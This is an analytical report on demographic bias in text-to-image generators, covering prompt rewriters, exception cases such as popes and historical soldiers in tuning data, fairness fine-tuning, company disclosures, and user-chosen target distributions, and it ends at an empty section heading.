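A language model that judges prompts has its own demographic biases, which can affect the image. When Park and colleagues had Qwen2.5 expand occupation prompts that didn't specify age, gender or appearance, it turned "an agricultural scientist" into a middle-aged man with a neatly trimmed beard and "a home health aide" into a woman in her late forties.

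To measure the effect, Park and colleagues compared the short prompts with the expanded ones on six generators. These are the bias scores from InternVL3, which they used as a second judge to check Llama 3.2:

| Generator | Short prompts | Expanded prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.756 | 0.841 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.773 | 0.861 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.805 | 0.851 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 0.837 | 0.859 |
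| SANA 1.5 | 0.845 | 0.878 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.848 | 0.881 |

The expanded prompts raised the skew score on all six models, and most on the two Stable Diffusion models, which had the least skew to begin with. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with expanded prompts was more skewed than Qwen-Image with short ones. The effect is less certain for SANA, because its score fell from 0.857 to 0.848 when Llama 3.2 was the judge.

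Part of the increase comes from the design of the test. Park and colleagues expanded each prompt once and drew ten pictures from that expansion, so a single mention of "a woman in her late 40s" would tend to produce ten women. A product that writes a new expansion for every picture would get more variety, to the extent that its language model varies its choices. The scoring may also contribute, because it penalizes the generator for following the text unless it also leaves out details that the rewriter added.

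A rewriter that specifies one person is therefore harmless as long as it doesn't specify the same person every time. Park and colleagues also had the built-in language model rewrite the user's prompt for fairness, but the rewrite left the person unspecified. "A doctor" became "A healthcare professional in diverse settings", which diversifies the surroundings but not the doctor. Bias hardly changed, going from 0.857 to 0.862 on SANA and from 0.859 to 0.850 on Qwen-Image. The rewriting in DivBench probably worked better because it names an actual gender and race. It may be safest for the language model to list the permitted values and for ordinary code to pick one at random.

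### Is the system prompt to blame?

Park and colleagues argue that the language models inside image generators are a cause of bias. In their six-model comparison, SANA and Qwen-Image had the highest scores on all four sets of prompts when InternVL3 was the judge. A revised version covers eight models and includes the default system prompts of FLUX.2 and OmniGen2.

This comparison can't isolate the language model's effect, because the generators also differ in training data and design. Qwen-Image's pictures are unusually alike in general. The average CLIP similarity between its pictures for the same prompt was 0.911, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.848 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. A generator that produces nearly the same picture ten times will usually produce the same gender ten times, whether or not its language model contains a stereotype.

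Park and colleagues looked for more direct evidence inside SANA by having Gemma 2 write a description for each prompt, using SANA's default system prompt, and comparing the gendered words with the people in the pictures. For "A farmer", all ten descriptions used male words and all ten pictures showed men. But overall, the descriptions and pictures agreed for only 64% of the occupation prompts, 55% of the simple prompts and 53% of the prompts with an activity. SANA never uses such a description when it generates pictures, so this is indirect evidence at best.

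They also asked the language model to choose between sentences such as "He is a botanist" and "She is a botanist", with and without the default system prompt. Without the prompt, 27% of the occupations that had leaned male became neutral, as did 36% of those that had leaned female. So the system prompt affects the language model's associations.

Much less of this effect reaches the pictures. Removing the system prompt lowered the average bias score across the whole benchmark only slightly, from 0.876 to 0.867 on SANA and from 0.902 to 0.890 on Qwen-Image. SANA's gender score rose from 0.906 to 0.916. If the system prompt were the main cause, removing it should have lowered the scores more. Park and colleagues originally called system prompts "a primary driver" of the bias. The conference version of *Aligned but Stereotypical?* calls them "an important pathway", which fits the numbers better.

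Deleting or rewording the system prompt won't do much on its own, because the image model and the language model's other associations still favour the same people. A language model's judgement about which attributes are open is useful only if a later step overcomes those defaults.

### Several people in one picture

That later step is harder when a prompt includes more than one kind of person. In a picture of a pope greeting nurses, the pope's gender is fixed and the nurses' genders are open. Steering the whole scene towards "female person" would also affect the pope, and steering it towards "male person" would make all the nurses men.

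*Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) describes a method for steering an image generator by moving the numerical representation of a prompt towards a chosen attribute. In tests on professions such as carpenter and judge, the method made FLUX's pictures vary more from one to the next. But *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports that it made the people within a single picture more alike than they were without steering.

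*Spatially Gated Demographic Steering* instead locates each person partway through generation, using the image model's attention maps, which record how strongly parts of the picture relate to each other and to the prompt. It then steers each person separately for the remaining steps. For strongly skewed occupations, this produced high racial and gender diversity within pictures from FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, with image quality close to normal.

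If a language model judged each person in the prompt, this method could vary the nurses' appearance without changing the pope's. The program would have to match each sentence about a face to the right figure in the unfinished picture, and a mismatch would apply a nurse's description to the pope.

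## Adding exception cases to the tuning data

A language model that judges prompts has to run every time someone requests a picture. A developer can instead teach the generator in advance to distinguish fixed attributes from open ones, by including exceptions in its tuning data. Google's account of the Gemini failure suggests this remedy, since Raghavan blamed tuning that had overlooked cases where showing a range of people was wrong.

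### Why examples of variety teach the wrong rule

Tuning a model means training it further on a set of examples. For a prompt rewriter, an example could be a prompt and a good rewrite of it. For an image model, it could be a prompt with suitable pictures, or a score for pictures the model has just generated. A single picture can't show variety, so either kind of model needs several examples per prompt or a score for a whole batch.

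Suppose a developer tunes a model on the prompts "a soldier", "a nurse", "a football player" and "someone walking a dog", and rewards a mix of genders and ethnicities for each. The intended rule is to vary whatever the prompt leaves open, but the rule "if there is a person, vary them" fits all four examples equally well. The two rules give different results only on prompts that the developer left out, such as "a German soldier in 1943".

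Adding that prompt, with white men as the right answer, rules out the blanket rule. Other wrong rules survive, including "stop varying people when the prompt contains a year". The developer needs further examples to exclude them:

| Tuning prompt | Desired pictures | "Vary everyone" | "Vary unless there is a year" | "Vary unless the facts settle it" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a soldier" | varied | right | right | right |
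| "a German soldier in 1943" | white men | wrong | right | right |
| "a German soldier in 2024" | varied | right | wrong | right |
| "a pope" | men only | wrong | wrong | right |

The prompts "a German soldier in 1943" and "a German soldier in 2024" form a contrasting pair, meaning that their wording is similar but they call for different treatment. "A soldier" and "a German soldier in 1943" are also a contrasting pair, but they differ in nationality as well as date, so a model could learn from them that Germans are always white. Adding the 2024 prompt prevents this because only the date changes.

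Someone also has to decide the correct output for each exception case. The German army of 1943 had an Indian Legion, so "white men" is correct only if "a German soldier" means a soldier from Germany. A mistake in the tuning data does more damage than a wrong label in a benchmark, because the generator learns it.

### Which exceptions, and how many

Adding more exceptions doesn't help much if the model can't recognize them. Suppose a share s of the tuning examples are exceptions, and the model can't distinguish them from open prompts. Under log loss, the usual training measure, its best policy is to skip diversification with probability s for every prompt. If 2% of the examples are exceptions, it will diversify popes 98% of the time. If half are exceptions, it will diversify popes half the time, but it will also return to stereotyped images of nurses half the time. Real models can distinguish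 some prompts, so they should do better, but too many exceptions could still bring the old defaults back. Contrasting pairs of exceptions and open prompts should therefore help more than a long list of popes.

The exceptions should cover all four grounds for fixing an attribute: the user's statement, a word's meaning, a rule and the historical record. They should also include partial exceptions such as "a female data engineer", where only gender is fixed. Examples of a Roman legion should show the range of peoples who served in it, or the model may learn that every historical group was uniform.

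Prompts that resemble an exception but should still produce varied images are useful too. "A Catholic bishop" and "a Church of England bishop" make a good pair, because the Catholic Church ordains only men but the Church of England has had female bishops since 2015. "US presidents so far" and "a US president in 2060" make another.

Setting aside a random tenth of the prompts is not enough to test the tuned model. If "a pope" is in the tuning data and "a cardinal" is in the test, a model can pass by learning about Catholic clergy. A harder test would leave out a whole kind of exception, for example by tuning on word meanings and rules and then testing on groups whose make-up can be determined only from the historical record. Success would suggest that the model had learned the condition for making an exception rather than a list of cases.

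The same test needs open prompts, scored for variety before and after the exceptions are added. Some should resemble the exceptions, such as "a soldier" or "a bishop", because the model is most likely to wrongly apply an exception to similar prompts.

The test also has to be large. If a generator makes no mistakes on 100 independent fixed prompts, its true error rate could still be as high as 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a popular app could regularly produce embarrassing pictures.

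### Fine-tuning for fairness

Shen and colleagues' method for Stable Diffusion shows how a developer could put exceptions into an image model's training. Their loss scores a batch of pictures of the same prompt against a target distribution. For example, a classifier might rate four pictures of a doctor as 95%, 90%, 80% and 60% likely to show a man, when the target is half men and half women. The program calculates each picture's chance of getting a "female" label if four genders were drawn at random from the target and any female labels went to the pictures that needed the least change. The picture rated 60% would get a female label unless all four draws were male, so its probability is 15/16. The probabilities for the pictures rated 80%, 90% and 95% are 11/16, 5/16 and 1/16.

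Training pushes each picture towards its more likely label, but only if that label's probability passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, training would push the 60% picture towards a woman and the 95% picture towards a man, and this part of the loss would not apply to the two pictures in between.

A second part of the loss preserves the rest of the picture. The program generates each picture again with an untuned copy of the model, starting from the same noise, and penalizes differences between the two pictures. The penalty is strongest when the original person already matches the goal, and weakest on the face when the person has to change. A third part keeps the faces realistic by comparing them with photographs.

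Training has to trace an error in the finished picture back through every denoising step. Calculating this exactly produced corrections so unstable that in one trial the loss had not fallen after 1,000 rounds. Shen and colleagues instead used an adjusted calculation that kept the corrections stable.

The loss allows a different target for each prompt. For "a pope", a developer could set the target to 100% male, and all four pictures would get male labels. Most of the originals would already match, so training would mostly leave them unchanged. A developer could also drop the target for exceptions and use only the preservation penalty, as Shen and colleagues do when a picture contains no face. The developer then wouldn't have to specify the right answer for each exception, but the model would keep whatever mistakes it made before.

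Shen and colleagues aimed to correct bias, and they extended their method to sports and personal descriptions by adding such prompts to the tuning data. The correction also carried over to unfamiliar wording, such as "A philosopher reading. Oil painting". Developers want this for open prompts, but the correction could also spread to prompts for popes, where they would not want it.

The risk is especially clear in a version of the method that trains only five "soft tokens", strings of numbers that take the place of words at the start of the prompt. Training these tokens alone greatly reduced gender bias. Because the same five tokens precede every prompt, they work much like a blanket diversity phrase learned through training. Their effect can still depend on the words that follow, so exceptions might work here too, but a developer would have to test this.

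Friedrich and colleagues write that fairness fine-tuning, including Shen and colleagues' method, tends to over-diversify where diversity doesn't fit. Their experiments compared guidance and prompt rewriting, so they did not measure this for fine-tuning. The claim is plausible, but the size of the effect is unknown.

Later work does include prompts that must not change. *EquiSteer* (2026) aims to balance the images generated for "a photo of a doctor" while leaving those for "a photo of a male doctor" unchanged. However, it steers the model during generation and involves no training, so it can't show what effect exception cases in the tuning data would have. The attributes it aims to preserve are also stated in the prompt, which makes them easier to detect than implied ones, such as the sex of a pope.

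### What Google and OpenAI have disclosed

Axios' *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024) reported Google's announcement on 28 August 2024 that Gemini would again generate images of people, about six months after the pause. Paying subscribers would get early access, in English. In *New in Gemini*, Google credited "technical improvements to the product", along with better evaluation sets, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke failures) and clear product principles.

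Better evaluation sets may well include the popes and soldiers that Gemini got wrong, but as tests rather than training examples. Google does not appear to have described its corrected tuning data or published an ablation, an experiment that removes one ingredient to measure its effect. Gemini also moved from Imagen 2 to Imagen 3 at the same time, so comparing its pictures from before and after the pause could not isolate the effect of the tuning.

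Google DeepMind's more recent *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) lists supervised fine-tuning among the safety measures but doesn't describe the examples used. It recommends the model for "historically accurate scenes" and reports human ratings of its quality, editing and factual infographics, but gives no results on the gender or ethnicity of the people shown. The only diversity it mentions measuring is the range of styles in non-natural images.

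In March 2025, OpenAI compared GPT-4o's image generation with DALL·E 3 on variety and accuracy. To measure variety, it ran open prompts such as "a doctor" 20 times each and counted how many prompts produced more than one gender, race or skin tone. To measure accuracy, it used prompts such as "The founding fathers" and measured how often the people shown had the expected attributes.

| Measure | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o |
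|---|---|---|
| Single-person prompts showing more than one gender | 35% | 46% |
| Single-person prompts showing more than one race | 52% | 85% |
| Single-person prompts showing more than one skin tone | 61% | 96% |
| Individuals labelled male | 86% | 79% |
| Individuals labelled white | 90% | 67% |
| Match with expected attributes on fixed prompts | 92% | 97% |

The newer system did better on every row, which is evidence that a developer can increase variety and reduce historical errors at the same time.

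The improvement on gender was modest. For 54% of the single-person prompts, all 20 attempts showed the same gender. GPT-4o's entropy score on gender, where 1 means an even split, was only 0.27. Calculating the score from the overall 79:21 split would give 0.74, so the published score must be an average over individual prompts. If the single-gender prompts scored zero, the mixed ones averaged about 0.59, roughly the score of an 86:14 split.

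The accuracy result also needs some caution because OpenAI does not say how many fixed prompts it used, and it chose only prompts with one expected answer, which excludes groups like the Roman legion. DALL·E 3's 92% looks much better than its performance on DoFaiR, where its pictures of historical crowds often included races that had not been there. OpenAI's prompts were probably easier, and its scoring was different.

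None of this shows that tuning data caused the improvement. GPT-4o generates images itself, with access to everything the language model has learned, and that difference from DALL·E 3 could alone explain why it has more information about the Founding Fathers. OpenAI did not publish a version with the same design but different tuning examples.

OpenAI planned to balance its outputs further by adding "more diverse examples" to post-training, the stage that follows a model's main training. This kind of data caused problems at Google when it lacked exception cases. OpenAI's accuracy test could catch such a problem if the company keeps running it on new versions.

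Outsiders can't tell whether it does. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) and *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) report how well the company's filters catch forbidden pictures, but give no figures for demographic variety or historical accuracy. The 2.5 card says that the models learned from "diverse datasets", but this refers to where the data came from. Users of the current products therefore have less published evidence on the question than GPT-4o users had in 2025.

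### Contrasting cases in language models

Researchers have studied a similar problem in language models that answer questions. This is only an analogy, but the developers of image generators haven't published comparable experiments.

Wang and colleagues wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions, half of which call for treating two groups differently and half for treating them the same. One question is about which headgear a clothes shop that bans hats could forbid an interviewee to wear. The right answer is a baseball cap, not a hijab, because American law requires employers to make reasonable allowances for religion.

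They use two scores. Difference awareness is the share of the "different" questions that a model answers correctly. Contextual awareness is the number of those correct answers divided by the sum of that number and the number of "same" questions on which the model wrongly singled out a group. A model that always singled out a group, and chose the right one whenever there was one, would score 1 on the first measure and 0.5 on the second. Together, the scores work much like the double test for image generators.

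General appeals to fairness seem to push models towards a blanket rule. When Wang and colleagues gave three large models four kinds of debiasing instruction, difference awareness fell in nearly every case. Some models correctly stated that women were over-represented in an occupation, then changed their answer when told to be fair. Prompts that encouraged more difference awareness raised it but lowered contextual awareness. This resembles adding exceptions that a model can't recognize, which also replaces one kind of error with the other.

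Earlier fairness benchmarks may have encouraged the blanket rule. Of the 37 that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 32 were built on the idea that a fair model treats every group alike. Among the ten models they tested, the more capable ones had better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness. Wang and colleagues suspect that difference awareness depends more on how developers tune a model, although comparing ten finished models can't prove this.

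Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, tested a method closer to contrasting pairs. The prompt included two worked examples from the same dataset, one calling for different treatment and the other for equal treatment. They ranked this method against four others, including no help. On two large models, GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.6-Luna, its average rank was 1.75 out of 5. On two small Qwen3 models, its average rank was 3.75, worse than the 2.75 for no help.

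Putting a contrasting pair in the prompt is not tuning, because the model's weights stay the same. But Google may have meant written instructions by "tuning", in which case the experiment is quite close to the remedy. The results suggest that a larger model may generalize from such a pair, while a smaller one gets confused, though two models of each size are too few to be sure.

Zhang and colleagues prefer a two-step method, in which the model first decides whether the groups should be treated differently and then answers the question. This method had the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. But that score covers only the questions where different treatment is right, so a model can score well by seeing differences everywhere, as many did. Eight of the ten models classified more than 96% of the questions about affirmative action as calling for different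 treatment, when only half did. An image generator that made the same error would exempt nurses from diversification as well as popes.

When Zhang and colleagues supplied the correct classification in the first step, the final answers improved on two of the four datasets but hardly changed on the other two. A model can evidently be given the correct classification and still fail to use it.

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests raises the same difficulty. If all the examples containing the word "kill" are threats, the model may refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program. Adding that question with a helpful answer serves the same purpose as adding the German soldier of 2024. Developers monitor text models for this kind of error. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* includes an automated test of whether the model answers borderline prompts while remaining safe.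 The test measures the model's behaviour, so it can't show how much any particular set of examples contributed to it.

These findings may not transfer to images. Wang and colleagues' questions name both groups and offer three answers, whereas a prompt such as "a pope" names no group and requires the model to produce a whole person. A language model's answer can be judged right or wrong on its own, but variety can be judged only across many pictures. An image model's text encoder may also represent "1943" too poorly for any number of examples containing the date to help much. The findings are most likely to apply to a prompt rewriter, which is itself a language model and could learn from contrasting pairs of text, although the image model would still have to follow the rewritten prompt.

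### The missing experiment

No public experiment appears to isolate the effect of exception data in an image generator. One could do so by tuning copies of the same model on three datasets. The first would contain only open prompts with varied people. The second would mix open prompts with exceptions on unrelated subjects, and the third would have the same number of exceptions arranged in contrasting pairs. All three datasets would have the same number of examples, and each copy would be tuned for the same number of steps. Repeating each run several times would show how much the results vary by chance.

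The researchers would then test the untouched model and all the copies on open prompts and on a kind of exception absent from training. If the second and third copies did equally well, pairing would be unnecessary. If images of popes became more accurate while images of nurses became less varied, the model had probably just learned to vary people less. Repeating the test with exceptions at 1%, 10% and 50% of the data would show the share at which stereotypes start to return.

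The experiment doesn't need Google's data. Shen and colleagues have released their code, and the main change would be to give each prompt its own target. Choosing and labelling the exceptions would probably take longer than the programming.

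## Letting users set the diversity

A developer can use retrieval, a language model's judgement or better tuning data to establish that a nurse's gender is open, but none of these determines how many nurses in a set of pictures should be women. That depends partly on what the pictures are for, which the user knows better than the developer does. The fourth remedy therefore gives users control over the attributes that the prompt and the facts leave open.

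### Four kinds of control

| Form of control | What the user has to do | If the user does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Stating attributes in the prompt | think of the attribute and type it | the generator's habits decide |
| Editing the rewritten prompt | read the rewrite and spot its assumptions | the rewriter's choice stands |
| Answering a clarifying question | wait for the question and have an answer | the assistant guesses |
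| Declaring a target distribution | choose a mix for a set of pictures | a preset target applies |

Users can state attributes in the prompt, as in "a female surgeon", without special software, and their words should take precedence anyway. But this only helps people who think of the attribute. In *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?*, Barve and colleagues interviewed 17 people in the United States about what they expected to see for prompts such as "a photo of a French person". Participants talked about backgrounds, poses, expressions and clothing, but rarely about gender or ethnicity. Yet two of them used "him" or "he" when they described a manager and a scientist, assuming a gender without treating it as a choice.

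A rewritten prompt makes such assumptions visible, but the user may have to find "a man in his forties" in a long paragraph. Hahn, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty*, display the system's assumptions in a "belief graph", which is easier to scan. A language model lists what is likely to appear in the picture, scores the importance of each attribute, and gives the attribute's possible values with their probabilities. For a homemade breakfast on a wooden table, one entry gave a 9% chance that the food was American. The user can correct any entry, and the program updates the prompt and the graph.

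A belief graph for the prompt "a nurse" could show "female, 90%" before the generator draws anything. Hahn and colleagues did not test demographic choices, but they surveyed 143 people who used image generators at least once a month, and 88% thought a graph of the things in the picture could help or was likely to help them. They were rating a proposed feature, so the figure measures interest, not how well people would use it.

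### Asking before drawing

Hahn and colleagues' prototypes also ask questions, and 91% of the people surveyed thought this could help. One prototype chooses its question by multiplying an attribute's importance by its entropy, a measure of the program's uncertainty.

This rule would work badly for stereotypes. If the language model gives a 95% chance that a chief executive is a man, the entropy is 0.29 bits. Four equally likely cuisines have an entropy of 2 bits, so if both attributes were equally important, cuisine would score about seven times as high as gender. The program would be least likely to ask about gender where its stereotype was strongest. The other two prototypes let a language model choose the question more freely, and they recovered more of the intended picture. But a language model that was confident in a stereotype could still fail to ask about it.

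Questions also take up the user's time. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) ran a preregistered study with 76 paid participants and 456 rounds. In each round, a participant saw a photograph, wrote a prompt to recreate it, and answered up to 15 questions from an assistant, stopping whenever they liked. Participants answered a median of three questions.

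The study compared a small language model with a copy trained to ask about the details most worth knowing. Participants answered an average of 2.81 questions per round with the trained copy and 4.90 with the original, and the trained copy's pictures were closer to the photograph. Its questions were about 21 words longer, but rounds took about 7 minutes instead of 9. Good training can evidently reduce the burden on users, but even people with a bonus at stake stopped after a few questions, so asking about ethnicity could mean not asking about setting, style or lighting.

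It would probably lose that competition. Pranav M R and colleagues define the value of a question a, given the conversation so far h, as

V(a | h) = E[max E(U | h, a, o)] − max E(U | h),

where o is the answer, U is the user's satisfaction, and each maximum is over the results the assistant could produce. A user who is happy with any doctor gains nothing from a question about the doctor's gender, so its value is about zero. But the harm from stereotyped pictures falls largely on other people, such as those who see them, and their interests are not part of U. An assistant trained only to satisfy the user would have little reason to ask about demographics.

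The participants were also copying a photograph, so most questions had a correct answer, whereas someone who types "a doctor" may never have thought about the doctor's ethnicity. Pranav M R and colleagues acknowledge that real requests can involve uncertain preferences or room for variation, and their study doesn't cover either.

### Declaring a target distribution

In *Who Defines Fairness?*, Marzia Binta Nizam and James Davis let users choose the mix for a whole set of pictures instead of describing each person. The method works as follows:

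1. The user chooses a uniform target, one based on statistics for a place such as the United States or the whole world, or a custom one.
2. For a target based on statistics, a language model identifies the subject of the prompt and returns the demographic groups, their shares, its sources and a confidence score.
3. If it finds no usable statistics, or its confidence is below a threshold, the program falls back on equal shares of the six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which comes from dermatology. The user can set a different fallback.
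4. The language model writes a prompt for each group, such as "a doctor who is Asian".
5. The program divides the pictures among these prompts according to the target, and it keeps a record of the target, sources and confidence score.

The method works through text alone, so it doesn't need access to the image model's weights. The language model adds 0.3 to 0.5 seconds for each new prompt. Nizam and Davis used GPT-4o and stored its sources, but they don't report checking whether those sources support its figures.

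Their example for "doctor" has a confidence score of 0.82 and four groups. The table shows how the program would divide 50 pictures under this target, and under a target halfway between these statistics and equal shares:

| Group | Share in the statistics | Exact number of pictures | Pictures allotted | Pictures with the halfway target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 55.2% | 27.60 | 27 | 20 |
| Asian | 19.7% | 9.85 | 10 | 11 |
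| Black | 5.8% | 2.90 | 3 | 8 |
| Other | 19.3% | 9.65 | 10 | 11 |

Ordinary rounding would give 28, 10, 3 and 10 pictures, which adds up to 51. The white group loses one because its exact number has the smallest fractional part. With equal shares, two groups would get 13 pictures and two would get 12.

An image model can't draw "Other", which is a category for forms and surveys. The language model has to decide who the ten doctors in that category are, so a fifth of the set depends on a choice the user didn't make.

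To measure the result, Nizam and Davis add up the squared differences between the observed shares p and the target shares q:

alignment error = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)².

Suppose the target is a third each of light, medium and dark skin, and the 50 pictures show 20 people with light skin, 13 with medium and 17 with dark. The observed shares are 0.40, 0.26 and 0.34, so the error is 0.0044 + 0.0054 + 0.0000, or about 0.010. The error is 0 for a perfect match and 0.667 if everyone falls into one group.

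### How even the pictures became

Nizam and Davis tested 36 prompts. Thirty named occupations, which they divided into high, moderate and low prestige, and six described people in other ways, such as "a friendly person" or "a person suspected of a crime". Their main image model was Realistic Vision 5.1, a version of Stable Diffusion that produces photorealistic portraits. For each prompt, they generated 50 pictures without an intervention and 50 more for each target they tried. A program estimated skin tone from the faces.

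They compared their uniform target with three other methods. One was Fair Diffusion, which steers the picture as it forms. Another was EntiGen, the set of ethical phrases from Bansal and colleagues. The third was ITI-GEN, which learns from reference photographs of each group. The table shows each method's error, measured against equal shares of light, medium and dark skin:

| Occupations | No intervention | EntiGen | ITI-GEN | Fair Diffusion | Uniform target |
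|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High prestige | 0.179 | 0.305 | 0.344 | 0.077 | 0.023 |
| Moderate prestige | 0.122 | 0.294 | 0.274 | 0.009 | 0.027 |
| Low prestige | 0.087 | 0.535 | 0.388 | 0.170 | 0.039 |
| Average | 0.129 | 0.378 | 0.335 | 0.086 | 0.030 |

The uniform target reduced the average error from 0.129 to 0.030, roughly the difference between a 59:33:8 split and a 46:33:21 split. Nizam and Davis conclude that their method had the lowest error in every prestige group, but Fair Diffusion had a lower error on occupations of moderate prestige. On low-prestige occupations, where the model already drew many people with dark skin, Fair Diffusion made the imbalance worse.

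The method also worked on three other image models. The average error fell from 0.147 to 0.013 on SDXL Turbo, from 0.039 to 0.012 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and from 0.029 to 0.007 on DALL·E 2. The published percentage reductions for DALL·E 2 don't match its errors, so it is better to rely on the errors.

One of the baseline figures also looks wrong. Nizam and Davis report that, without an intervention, 69% of the people in high-prestige occupations had the second-lightest skin type and under 2% had dark skin. Those shares imply an error of at least 0.22, but the table gives 0.179. If the shares are right, the method improved on the baseline by more than the table shows.

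A bigger difficulty is that the errors for occupations don't measure whether the pictures met the declared target. The target gave equal shares to ethnic groups such as white, Asian and Black, but the measurement used three bands of skin tone. Even if the program drew every ethnic group in equal numbers, the three bands might not be equal. Nizam and Davis say that ethnicity and skin tone don't correspond one to one, and they chose skin tone because it is visible in a picture.

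The other six prompts are a cleaner test because their target was a set of skin types. For the criminal stereotypes, which had skewed towards darker skin, each of the six types came within 2 percentage points of its intended 16.7% share.

A set of images can also meet a target while everyone in a group looks alike. One test used a deliberately lopsided target of 80% Black, 10% Indian, 5% white and 5% Asian. Of the 50 people in the pictures, 43 had the darkest of the six skin types and nobody had the second-darkest, although Black people have a wide range of skin tones.

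### Why EntiGen overshot

With EntiGen, 78% of the people in high-prestige occupations had dark skin, as did 77% in moderate-prestige and 93% in low-prestige ones, against a target of 33%. Nizam and Davis attribute the excess to the captions in the training data. People who caption pictures of doctors or judges seldom mention light skin, because they treat it as normal, but they mention dark skin more often. The image model therefore learns a strong association for words about dark skin and a weak one for words about light skin.

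This explanation doesn't quite fit EntiGen as Bansal and colleagues designed it, because their phrase "irrespective of their skin color" doesn't specify a light or dark tone. The explanation could still apply if captions that mention skin colour at all tend to accompany pictures of darker-skinned people. Nizam and Davis describe EntiGen as using hard-coded variations, so they may have tested more explicit wording. ITI-GEN also overshot, although it learns from photographs.

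How the methods distribute their instructions probably matters too. EntiGen adds the same phrase to all 50 prompts, so if the phrase pulls towards dark skin, it affects every picture. The target-based method describes dark skin only in the prompts assigned that skin tone. If the model responds weakly to "light skin", this does little harm for doctors, because it draws them with light skin by default. It should matter more for low-prestige occupations, where the default is darker, and the target-based method's error on the main model is highest for those occupations.

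### Historical prompts and low confidence

Nizam and Davis tested 36 prompts, all of which left skin tone open. They did not test historical groups or prompts such as "a pope", so their results cover only half of the double test.

A target based on statistics might handle popes well, because the statistics would show that all of them were men. A uniform target gives equal weight to every group the language model returns. If the model returned both men and women for "a pope", half the pictures would show women, and choosing the uniform target would have the same effect as blanket diversification.

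The fallback is riskier because it would add the most variety when the program had the least information. For example, a language model may have low confidence about the crowd at an eighteenth-century riot, and the program would then draw all six skin types equally often. For historical prompts, searching for facts or asking the user before applying any target would be safer. A developer could also have a language model identify the open attributes first and apply the target only to those.

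Nizam and Davis did not test the method with users and leave to future work the question of how people would specify targets. People may find "uniform" easy to choose but struggle to specify a custom mix of gender, ethnicity and age. Two genders, four ethnic groups and three age bands make 24 combinations.

### Which mix should an open prompt get?

A uniform mix is the usual standard in bias research. Bansal and colleagues give an even split a perfect score, and so do Park and colleagues, who developed FairPro. A uniform mix requires no statistics and treats no group as the default. But the result depends on the choice of categories. FairFace's seven categories include East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian, so equal shares would make 43% of the people Asian in the broad sense. If the categories were white, Asian, Black and other, the figure would be 25%.

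National statistics usually serve as a benchmark rather than a recommendation, as they did for Bianchi and colleagues. They suit a report on the workforce better than a careers brochure meant to attract groups with few members in the profession, and American figures make little sense for a user in Lagos.

National statistics also reflect past exclusion, and Nizam and Davis treat this inconsistently. They reject arrest records as a target for "a person suspected of a crime" because the records partly reflect policing patterns. Yet they accept the make-up of the medical profession as a possible target for "a doctor", even though it reflects who has had access to medical school. Treating the two differently may be justified, since pictures of suspects can do more damage. But that is a value judgement by the developer, and a user who sees only "low confidence" could mistake it for a lack of data.

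Developers have supported a global mix. When OpenAI changed DALL·E 2 in 2022, it aimed to reflect the diversity of the world's population, and Google gave a similar reason for the variety in Gemini. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) compares neutral faces from eight models with world population estimates. Four models produced more than 60% men, while two produced more than 80% women. In six models, over 80% of the faces appeared to be between 20 and 39 years old.

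World population figures are a reasonable standard for images of "a person", but applied to "a surgeon" they would produce many images of children. A global target for surgeons would need statistics on the world's surgeons, and a breakdown by ethnicity is harder to find. Even an accurate global mix would look odd in a leaflet for a clinic in Kyoto.

Nizam and Davis defend letting users choose the mix, because people can reasonably disagree about which target is right. However, the people shown in the pictures may have a stronger claim to decide than the user does. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes a way to give them a say. Three organizations took part, representing blind and partially sighted people in Kenya, people of short stature in Kenya, and little people in the United States. Each had already assembled 400 photographs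 that showed how its community wanted to appear.

A designated leader in each community then rated generated pictures from 1 to 5, and the researchers trained a model to predict the ratings. Its predictions agreed with the community's ratings significantly better than standard image scores did. The model was unreliable for one community that rated fewer pictures than planned.

The Kenyan blindness organization wanted pictures of blind students in education and careers, to counter the belief that educating them is pointless. A target distribution can't express this, because it specifies how many blind people appear but not what they are doing. Asking a community how it wants to be shown doesn't settle how many pictures other groups should get, because the community has no special authority over that.

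For small sets, moving away from a strong default matters more than which reasonable target replaces it. Suppose a user asks for four chief executives. If each has a 5% chance of being a woman, the chance that at least one woman appears is 19%. At a national share of 30%, the chance rises to 76%, and at an even split, to 94%.

### What people prefer when they see the results

Barve and colleagues showed 17 participants pairs of image sets side by side, one made from the original prompts and one from prompts that GPT-4o had rewritten to reduce stereotypes. In 153 comparisons, participants preferred the revised set 72 times and the original 66 times, and were undecided 15 times. The difference is far too small to show a general preference, especially since each person made nine of the choices.

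The revised sets differed from the originals in more than diversity. They often showed groups instead of one person, and they changed the clothing and background. The dietitians, for example, were still all women but appeared in more public settings. Lower relevance, rather than greater diversity, may therefore explain why some participants rejected the revised images.

One participant first said a set of light-skinned women matched their idea of "a beautiful person". After seeing the revised set, they preferred it for its range of ethnicities and genders. If this is common, asking people to choose a target before they see any pictures will miss preferences they form only by comparing results. A program could show small sample sets for two or three targets and let the user pick one.

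People can recognize diversity without preferring it overall. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* reports 65 sessions in which raters compared group pictures from its method with those from five others. They judged its method's pictures more diverse 88–90% of the time, but in overall preference the method roughly tied with four of the five. Raters also agreed much more about which picture was more diverse than about which was better.

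### Most people may never change the setting

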